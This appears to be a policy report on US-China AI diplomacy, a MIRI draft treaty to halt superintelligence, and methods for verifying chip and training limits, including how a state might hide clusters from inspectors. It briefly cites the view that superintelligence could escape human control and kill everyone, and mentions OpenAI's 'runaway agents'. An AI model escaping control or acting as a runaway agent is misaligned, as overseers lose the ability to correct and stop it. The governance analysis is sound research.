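The American account of the AI talks in Shenzhen comes mostly from interviews and remarks to reporters. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. This would cover far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

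Trump described something vaguer, saying that he and Xi both thought at least minimal guardrails would be good. When a reporter asked what that meant, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz.

The Chinese account is more formal and less committal. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely on AI safety risks and to ensure that AI always stays under human control. According to the foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account describes no specific safety mechanism that the leaders agreed on, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules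 as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes.

The two accounts are compatible. Both endorse human control as a principle, and neither mentions a limit on training models. Only the American account includes a specific commitment on military operations, and the source for that commitment is a television interview. If a Chinese commander lets software choose targets, Beijing can say it never published such a promise, and Washington could say the same if an American commander did so. Bessent's wording is also open to interpretation, since a person who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is "involved" in the decision.

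### Global rules, a slowdown and chips

Trump opposes international rules on AI. In Shenzhen he rejected "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA, though he added that the technology had some bad elements and that people had to watch it. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A direct line to Beijing fits this position, because the United States can warn China about an incident without accepting an international agency or slowing American companies.

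Xi supports international rules, and at a conference in Shanghai in July he called for shared governance and technical standards. But he has not proposed a slowdown, and China has a reason to avoid one, because American companies would keep their lead if everyone stopped at today's level. The Soviet Union had the same objection to a freeze on nuclear weapons before it caught up.

The American government is also trying to stop China from catching up. On 16 November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. The new rules extend to data centres in other countries, where Chinese customers had been able to rent computing power from chips they could not buy. Bessent said that the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia. He added that few Chinese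 orders were coming in because China was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind.

China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rules. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China supplies rare earths and other minerals that American manufacturers need, and the two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

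Export controls limit AI development, but the United States imposed them without China's agreement. China has no duty to declare its chips, and it has good reason to conceal how many it has smuggled in or made. If the controls work, they also preserve the kind of gap between the two countries that obstructed nuclear limits in the 1960s. The United States could conceivably relax them in return for inspections, but Bessent presents the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which makes that lead hard to trade away.

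### Whether limits follow a hotline

LaRoche calls an AI hotline "a step in the right direction". In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson compares the present with the late 1950s and early 1960s and argues that the two governments should go much further, moving rapidly to a détente based on AI arms control. He argues that less competition between the superpowers would also ease the pressure on American AI companies to behave ruthlessly. He concedes there is little sign of such an agreement. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

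The 1963 hotline did not produce the test ban. Diplomats had already been negotiating the ban for five years, although its arrival less than seven weeks after the hotline seems to favour the optimists. Other hotlines have not led to limits on weapons. India and Pakistan have had a military hotline since 1971 and have no agreed limits on their nuclear arsenals. The United States and China set up a line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call.

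The conditions that helped the superpowers in 1963 and 1972 are mostly missing too. OpenAI's runaway agents alarmed people in the industry, but nobody feared that they would start a war. Chinese developers are behind, and Washington intends to keep them there. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to hold talks. That is plausible, but a country that feels safely ahead has less reason to accept limits. Large data centres are the closest equivalent to missile silos, which could be counted, but neither government has offered to discuss them.

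Chan's forecast therefore looks right for the next few years, unless a serious accident frightens both governments. The superpowers took almost nine years to get from the hotline to their first limit on launchers. At the same pace, the United States and China would agree on their first limit in the summer of 2035, the year they pause frontier development in the Plan A scenario. If Amodei is even roughly right about how quickly AI is improving, that would be too late.

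A smaller step might be possible sooner. The 1971 agreement required each superpower to report a list of events, but neither had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. The AI channel has no such list yet. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where they could at least agree on what counts as an incident and who answers the calls.

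## A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Neither the United States nor China has proposed a limit on training AI models, but researchers at the research institute MIRI have drafted an agreement for them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has 15 articles, with notes on each, that would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, possibly for decades. The researchers published a conference version in July 2026. They think superintelligence built with today's methods could escape human control and kill everyone, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify stopping.

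A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also work at MIRI. The two drafts share most of their wording and their main numerical limits, but they distribute power very differently.

### Who would run it

Article I commits each member not to develop or deploy superintelligence, and to prevent any work that materially advances towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, so members would treat any unauthorised work beyond the technical limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The American consultants of 1946 proposed treating unauthorised uranium mines the same way.

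Under Article III, an Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Both would have to consent to any new decision, and either could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who would coordinate inspections and update the rules. The head of that body could change a limit immediately if delay were dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval.

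Scher and colleagues start with these two countries because they lead the field. They estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Other states would therefore have to join, but the Council would decide which ones to consult. Under Article XIV, the Council could also amend the agreement without their votes. An amendment to the NPT, by contrast, binds only the countries that ratify it.

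The treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create an International Superintelligence Agency, which would be much more like the IAEA. All members would meet at least once a year, with one vote each. The agency's council would have 15 seats, with five reserved for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten filled by election. Most decisions would need only a majority, and no state would have a veto. Smaller countries would find this fairer, but the United States or China could be outvoted on whether foreign inspectors may enter one of its military data centres.

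The choice matters most for the "challenge inspections" in Article X, which give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Scher and colleagues model these on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it. Their draft instead requires the Council's unanimous consent, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. Each government would also run its own checks, using its intelligence services and everything the technical staff collected. Those checks might reveal cheating, but they would not give inspectors access to the site.

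### The limits on training and chips

Article IV sets three limits on training. The largest cluster that could legally stay undeclared would have 16 chips of a standard type, and the table shows how long it would take to reach each limit.

| Limit | What happens above it | Time at 40% utilisation | Time on Scher and colleagues' assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10²² FLOP** | Training needs approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
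| **10²³ FLOP** | Further training of existing models is illegal | 6 months | 73 days |
| **10²⁴ FLOP** | All training is illegal | 5 years | 2 years |

The draft treaty's highest training limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP in several proposed oversight rules. Developers had already passed it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training is dangerous. They chose a limit below the level at which they would expect danger with 2025 methods, and left some room for those methods to improve.

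Governments have agreed to caps below current levels before, as in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. AI models are harder to scrap because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 of them had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in training, and anyone could download the files of many of these. The draft therefore leaves these models in use and limits further training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

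A developer planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. It would also need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, so a start-up in Ohio could need Chinese approval to train a medium-sized model. The technical staff could ease the rules for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. The book's treaty is more lenient here, because a run counts as approved if the agency neither objects nor asks for more time within 30 days.

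Article V would require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Large data centres could stay where they were. Owners of smaller clusters would keep their chips but might have to move them to a bigger facility and use them remotely.

The limits on training and on chips are meant to work together. The draft counts an H100 as performing 990 trillion operations per second, so the formula for training time gives:

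10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 5 years

Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which doubles the chip's speed. On either estimate, a small hidden cluster would take a very long time to break the main limit, so inspectors can concentrate on larger ones. Ten such clusters working together would need only six months, which is why the draft also forbids owners from networking them.

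The 10²³ limit is much less secure. A cheat could download a powerful model and train it further, passing the limit in six months, or in 73 days on the faster assumptions, without owning enough chips to have to declare them. This may be the more tempting route, since the expensive initial training is already done. Lowering the cluster limit to eight chips, an option Scher and colleagues mention, would only double the time and would make enforcement harder. Article V gives members 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, but the paper's timetable allows two years for those with fewer than 100 chips.

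A declared data centre, by contrast, could cross the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours if it ran 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation, well before a challenge inspection had to begin. Crossing the limit would not in itself be a catastrophe, and the site would need about a month to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. But a month is much less than the year's warning that the negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal wanted, so the draft depends on having monitors in the building all the time.

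Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and dismantling the factories that make them, which might lengthen a country's breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it because people would lose the use of existing AI.

### The ban on research

A limit on compute would weaken as methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third every year. After two years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would need a ninth as much, and the hidden cluster could train it in less than seven months. A cheat who waited two years before starting would therefore finish long before one who started at once. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required to about a seventh.

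Article VIII therefore restricts research as well. It covers methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, and better designs and manufacturing techniques for AI chips. The technical staff would divide this work into "controlled" research, which could continue under monitoring, and "banned" research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted. The book's treaty is broader and restricts all research into forms of AI other than machine learning.

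To enforce the ban, each government would set penalties for its own researchers. American and Chinese officials would also interview people who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. But they estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and they accept that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue an unconventional approach unnoticed. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that benign AI work is difficult to distinguish from dangerous work.

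### What the draft copies and what is new

Much of the text adapts earlier treaties, sometimes word for word.

| Clause | Model | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| **Cap on training** | 1974 treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons | Technical staff can revise the cap |
| **No interference with satellites** | 1972 treaty on missile defences | Applies to all members |
| **Challenge inspections** | Chemical Weapons Convention | The Council must agree unanimously |
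| **No supplies to non-members** | NPT and Chemical Weapons Convention | Covers commercial chips and the machines that make them |
| **Withdrawal to protect "supreme interests"** | NPT and Chemical Weapons Convention | The departing state gives up its chip clusters |
| **Ban on research** | National secrecy laws and voluntary codes | Binds civilian researchers in every member state |

The research ban has the weakest precedents. Scher and colleagues cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. They also cite a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. But the Act is the law of one country, and the Asilomar agreement was voluntary. Chemical weapons inspectors don't stop chemists from finding cheaper ways to make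 plastics, and the NPT expressly protects research into peaceful nuclear energy. A treaty that prevented companies around the world from improving a legal commercial product would be new.

Another of their examples is closer to AI but less encouraging. Until 1996, the United States classed encryption as a weapon under its export controls. By the time it relaxed the rules, businesses needed encryption and programmers in other countries could write their own.

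### Outsiders and states that leave

Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone in a country outside the agreement. People there could still rent monitored chips over the internet, unless the members decided to stop that too. Access to chips would then be an inducement to join, as reactor fuel was for the IAEA, and it could be a strong one because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. Taiwan could not easily join a treaty alongside China, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it promise to follow the rules and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

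A country that wanted to stay out of the treaty would have much less freedom than India or Pakistan had under the NPT. Article XII allows any member to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The member should try sanctions first if there is time. It must limit the attack to what is necessary, explain it publicly and stop once the threat has passed. Other members promise not to retaliate.

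This turns the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe into a treaty right. Scher and colleagues base it on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to a state that has suffered an armed attack, and a training run is not obviously one. A country that never signed the treaty would also have made no promise not to retaliate.

Article XV requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT. During that year it must hand over or destroy its chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it remains open to attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond anything they could readily find in earlier treaties. On paper, the terms would stop a state from withdrawing and then building what the treaty bans, as North Korea did with the NPT. A small country might comply, but the United States or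 China almost certainly would not, and nobody could safely compel either of them. The draft's notes suggest that each might install switches that could shut down the other's data centres, but this would require a great deal of trust in whoever controlled them.

### Objections and replies

The treaty's most obvious drawback is that people would lose whatever benefits better general-purpose AI would have brought. Scher and colleagues concede this, and also that the United States would give up its technological lead. They reply that people could keep today's models and go on developing specialised ones, and that no other industry would tolerate a 10% chance of killing everyone. They think a five-year pause, as in the Plan A scenario, might reduce the risk substantially but could be too short, since nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. The restrictions might end once researchers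 had been solving such problems for several years and agreed on methods that work. This defence of the treaty depends on the risk estimate, so someone who puts the danger at one in a thousand could accept every technical claim in the draft and still oppose it.

Critics may also fear that the agreement would concentrate power. Governments would gather chips in a few places and keep lists of researchers, and one of the two governments in charge is a one-party state. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse these powers, and suggest keeping the powers narrow and open to outside scrutiny. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would command it. That danger is real only if somebody learns to control superintelligence, which they consider unlikely on the current path. If they are right,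 the fairer comparison is between more intrusive government and extinction, and the case for the agreement again depends on the estimate of risk.

The treaty's drafters say that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that they take no pleasure in proposing it. They defend the restrictions by arguing that AI capability comes from both compute and algorithms, so developers limited in one would make progress through the other. Given the treaty's aim, this argument is hard to fault. It also means that anyone who finds the research ban unacceptable has to doubt whether the training limits would last.

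Some progress would continue even with the ban. The draft therefore calls for continued testing of the models that developers may still train, and for lower limits if those models turn out to be more capable than expected. But repeated cuts would eventually reach home computers, which Scher and colleagues do not want anyone to monitor.

A delay would also undermine the draft, because it mainly controls the training of new models and assumes that existing ones are safe to run. In August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of AI research, inspectors would also have to control how people use models, which would be far more intrusive. Writing code is only part of research, but now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, the assumption looks weaker than it did when they made it.

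They admit that the political will for a treaty does not exist, but expect it to appear once leaders understand the danger. They offer a hypothetical path in stages. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then set up secure lines of communication, share confidential reports on powerful systems and give advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits would follow only after that. The incident channel of September 2026 fits the second stage, but the two governments have not agreed to notify each other of training runs. Leaders may also understand the argument and still prefer to try to win the race to superintelligence.

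### Prohibition or audits

Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI and is one of the people behind the MAGIC proposal, called an international prohibition on superintelligence "the only solution" in Persuasion in June 2026. He wants the United States to ban its development at home and then negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement with other countries. Members would deter outsiders with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. He does not mention military force or give a figure for compute or chips. These omissions make his proposal easier to support than the MIRI draft, but negotiators would still have to decide which training runs to forbid.

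Miotti points out that the idea has backers from across American politics. In late 2025 Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both called for a prohibition. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have asked for binding limits. To those who doubt that China would cooperate, Miotti replies that people were once just as pessimistic about nuclear non-proliferation, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But deterrence may explain that more than the NPT does, and several countries have acquired the bomb since the treaty took effect.

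*Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of an earlier ControlAI plan, also discusses China and argues that the plan misjudges how one-party states work. The same objection applies to MIRI's draft, which relies partly on whistleblowers to check compliance. A treaty clause alone would not protect a Chinese engineer who reported a secret state project to foreigners.

Earlier proposals left more to be decided later. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of compute, and emergency plans, but left members to negotiate an enforcement agency afterwards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) focuses on the technical and legal mechanisms needed to stop large training runs, which it calls a "Compute Pause Button".

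*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a milder "conditional" treaty. It also sets a compute threshold, but developers that cross the threshold face audits rather than an automatic ban. Government AI safety institutes or other public bodies would test the model with some access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security, risk management and safety culture. Cloud companies would have to know who was renting their chips. Unlike the MAGIC proposal, the treaty would not exempt an international research laboratory. Development could continue unless the audits found an unacceptable risk.

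Governments could agree to a conditional treaty much more easily, since they would not have to accept in advance that superintelligence is likely to kill everyone. Audits would also build on what the industry has begun to accept, such as the outside evaluators Amodei proposed and the auditors in the White House accord. Scher and colleagues, however, want developers to stop before they have trained a dangerous model. By the time a developer fails an audit, it may already have trained such a model and may have several copies. A conditional treaty would therefore need a threshold low enough for auditors to detect danger several models ahead, and a prior agreement on which results would stop the next training run.

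## Whether AI chips can be tracked like fissile material

Bans, audits and pauses all depend on inspectors who can find AI chips and tell what they are computing. Two researchers have asked whether nuclear practice could help. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, expected AI inspectors to face problems familiar from nuclear arms control. They would have to check governments as well as companies, protect secrets, catch well-funded cheats and keep a nationwide count of items that also have civil uses. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for policing large training runs by monitoring the chips that perform them.

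Two longer studies followed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) described six layers of checks, three based on hardware and three on people. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that governments could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing but could do so after about five years of serious effort. The table draws on both studies and on *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

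| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Production records and a chip registry** | How many chips exist and who owns them | Chips sold earlier; what a chip computes | Companies keep records, but no international registry exists |
| **Satellite images** | Large data centres | Small or well-hidden sites; what happens inside | In use |
| **Electricity data** | Large, steady loads | Small sites; whether the load is AI | Data exist, but utilities must cooperate |
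| **On-site inspection** | Whether declared chips are present and intact | Undeclared sites | Possible now, untested at scale |
| **Re-running parts of a training run** | False declarations | Undeclared runs; skilful forgeries | Needs research |
| **Sensors and network monitors** | Undeclared work on declared chips | Small diversions | Needs development |
| **Security features in chips** | The code and data a chip used | Older chips; cheats who break the security | Partly built in, not yet secure enough |
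| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Anything that staff know | Small, loyal teams | Ready now |

### From the factory to the data centre

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins each one to its memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

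Inspectors at these plants could count the chips and track them to the buyer. Shavit proposes a directory that links each chip's unique number to its owner. If a batch disappeared on the way, the last recorded holder would have to account for it. Owners would report resales and damaged chips, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips against the directory.

Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking AI chips would be technically sufficient today. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants, and nobody could yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. Their analysis leaves out law, commerce and sovereignty, which may be harder problems. China makes AI chips too, so it would have to admit inspectors to its factories.

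A registry of chip owners would also reveal little about who uses the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from a research group that tracks AI, most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. An inspectorate would therefore need rental records from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) offers a rough public substitute, with estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use.

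### Looking for undeclared sites

Analysts can recognise a large data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

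Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. They warn that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better. They also can't rule out that a determined government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Electricity records can narrow the search, but a steady load of 10 MW is not unusual. According to a 2023 estimate, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed that size, and aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW. An inspector would still have to visit the site or find someone who knew what was in it.

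### Checking what declared chips compute

An inspector can't tell what a chip is computing by seeing it in a data centre. Shavit's solution starts with the chip's firmware, its basic built-in software, which would copy the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments and record a short digital fingerprint of it. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

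Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and ask for the matching records. To test a record, they would take one intermediate version of the model, repeat a short stretch of training and compare the result with the next saved version. The two should be identical apart from small differences that the hardware introduces. If the record passes, inspectors learn how much compute the run used and what data went into it.

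Researchers have forged records that passed earlier versions of the test, and no known version is provably secure. The same chips run other programs, such as climate models, and firmware cannot easily distinguish them from AI training. Shavit would exempt some chips until researchers solve that problem.

The number of chips inspectors must examine depends on the size of the training run they are trying to detect. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and someone completes a forbidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. The run would use about one chip in 8,000, so inspectors would have to examine roughly 19,000 chips a month for a 90% chance of finding at least one that was used in it.

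That is 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector can check 1,000, the work would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021, according to Shavit. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI draft, would require about 2,300 inspectors.

Baker and colleagues would also measure chips from the outside, using sensors to record how much power they used and network monitors to sample the data passing between them. Inspectors could then compare the total computing work done with the work declared, much as the IAEA checks a plutonium plant's material accounts.

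Small measurement errors matter here too. With accuracy only to within 5%, a site with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of 5,000. At 40% utilisation, those 5,000 chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, five times the MIRI draft's absolute limit. Baker and colleagues accept that such sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a little undeclared work.

Developers also have to protect their models and data from the inspectors. Harack and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both governments would build and guard. The developer's own site would produce fingerprints of its data as it worked. Later, the developer would bring the data to the neutral site, where software would check that the fingerprints matched and run the agreed tests. Only the results would leave the building, so China could confirm an American model's compliance without obtaining a copy of the model.

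Harack and colleagues think engineers might design and install suitable monitoring devices within several months. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because many of these technologies don't exist yet or have never faced a serious attacker. They found only $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on one of the leading designs, while the IAEA's nuclear verification budget is €171.4 million a year.

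### Locks on chips, and people who talk

Chips could also enforce the rules by running only with a valid licence. Some AI chips already have related features that let an outsider confirm what software they are running while keeping the data secret. But hardware security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 alone researchers found 55 flaws in comparable Intel and AMD technology.

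A flaw in the hardware usually can't be repaired once the chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A Chinese company also could not be sure that an American chip had no hidden off switch, because nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Devices outside the chip avoid some of this difficulty because both sides can build them from simpler parts.

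Interviews, whistleblower schemes and spying need much less preparation. Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 0.5% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would report it. With 50 people, the chance would be 22%.

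Those figures are probably too high for a secret state project, which would choose its staff for loyalty and watch them closely. AI may also make such projects easier to keep secret, because fewer people need to know about them if models do more of the programming. People would still have to build and maintain the data centre.

### A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips

Baker and colleagues assume that a cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection, so a system of checks is roughly as strong as its weakest part. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the weakest part to be the search for hidden sites. The eight sets of proposals they reviewed paid more attention to monitoring known chips.

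Suppose a government hides 10,000 chips of the H100 class and wants to repeat a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation is 40%:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

The site would have to stay hidden for all that time while drawing at least 10 MW. It might well draw 14 MW, since Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses about twice the rated power of its chips. A model that arrived four years late would be of little use in an open race, but during a pause it could match the best legal model.

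Better algorithms shorten the wait. The table assumes that the cheater has access to them and that they cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third each year, the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

| When training starts | Compute needed | Time with 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Now** | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 years | 40,000 |
| **In 1 year** | 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 16 months | 13,000 |
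| **In 2 years** | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 months | 4,400 |
| **In 3 years** | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 54 days | 1,500 |

A cheat who started now and could adopt each improvement during the run would finish in about 18 months. After about 15 months of progress, a cluster of fewer than 10,000 chips could repeat the run within a year, and satellites might miss a cluster that small.

A shorter run also gives inspectors less time. If they have a 10% chance of finding the site in any one year, they have about a 34% chance over four years but only a 4% chance over five months. The four-year figure is slightly more than they need to deter cheating in Gan's example of an AI pause.

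The calculation may overstate how easy cheating would be, because it assumes that the training works the first time and that the government has the necessary data and expertise. A pause might also slow the improvement in algorithms, since some of the experiments behind it need a lot of compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that inspectors review the methods used on monitored chips. This would keep forbidden algorithms out of the largest data centres, but it could not stop researchers from developing them at a secret site and using them there.

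How high the limit is set matters just as much. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals for absolute limits on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The hidden cluster would need almost eight years to reach the highest limit and less than three days to reach the lowest. About 80 chips could reach the lowest in a year. A strict limit leaves more margin for improvements in algorithms, but inspectors would have to enforce it by finding sites that no satellite can distinguish from an ordinary building.

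### How chips compare with uranium

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines how each of the agency's methods could help AI inspectors. Many of the methods carry over, including declarations, seals, cameras and random visits, but AI chips and fissile material are less alike than the methods for controlling them.

| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips and models |
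|---|---|---|
| **Measurability** | Inspectors can weigh the material, and physics determines how much a bomb needs | Inspectors can count chips, but nobody knows how many a dangerous model needs |
| **Existing stock** | Nuclear-armed states hold most of the material usable in weapons | Companies own most chips, and outsiders can't trace them all |
| **Civil demand** | Large for reactor fuel, small for weapons-grade material | Large, and often for the same chips that could break a limit |
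| **Copying** | Every bomb needs its own material | A model can be copied at almost no cost |
| **Pace of change** | The amount needed for a bomb changes little over decades | The compute needed for a given capability falls every year |

In some respects, chips are easier to control than fissile material. Each can carry a unique number, and far fewer companies can make chips than can mine uranium. Chips also have to run to be useful, which draws power and gives off heat, whereas Iran's enriched uranium can sit in a tunnel for years without doing either. A hidden stock of chips also loses value as newer ones appear, although better algorithms offset some of that loss.

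Uranium is easier to measure than AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against objective standards. AI researchers have no comparable way to examine a model and show what harm it could do. An inspector could prove that a company had used too many chips without being able to tell whether the resulting model was dangerous.

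Civil demand for AI chips is a harder political problem. Power stations run on uranium enriched to around 5%, so a government that enriches it to 90% would be expected to explain why. A data centre can use the same chips to train a forbidden model as it uses to train a medical model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors would therefore have to examine ordinary business much more closely, and companies would have more to lose from delays and leaks.

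### Chips already sold and training across many sites

A registry that began today would start with a large backlog of chips already sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts their total computing power at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. But Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so declarations from these five American companies would cover most of it.

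Koopmanschap and Barten use an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of them to named companies. It attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller or unknown owners. Epoch AI usually counts in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips may differ.

Further work could probably reduce the unexplained part to around a million chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That would still be enough for a hundred clusters like the one in the example. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had matched just 15% of the total to particular data centres, though it was looking only for the largest ones.

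Governments could require owners to declare their existing chips when an agreement began, and could fit those chips with external monitors. Tracking new chips would stop the hidden stock from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, if the tracking worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when a country joined. That search would have to be thorough, because a cluster missed at the start would become more useful as algorithms improved.

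A developer can also spread a training run over several sites. This has traditionally been inefficient, because chips must exchange data constantly during training and connections between distant buildings are slow. Harack and colleagues assume that the loss of efficiency will become small, and design their checks to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Their assumption is deliberately pessimistic, but Baker and colleagues also note that training across many sites is increasingly successful.

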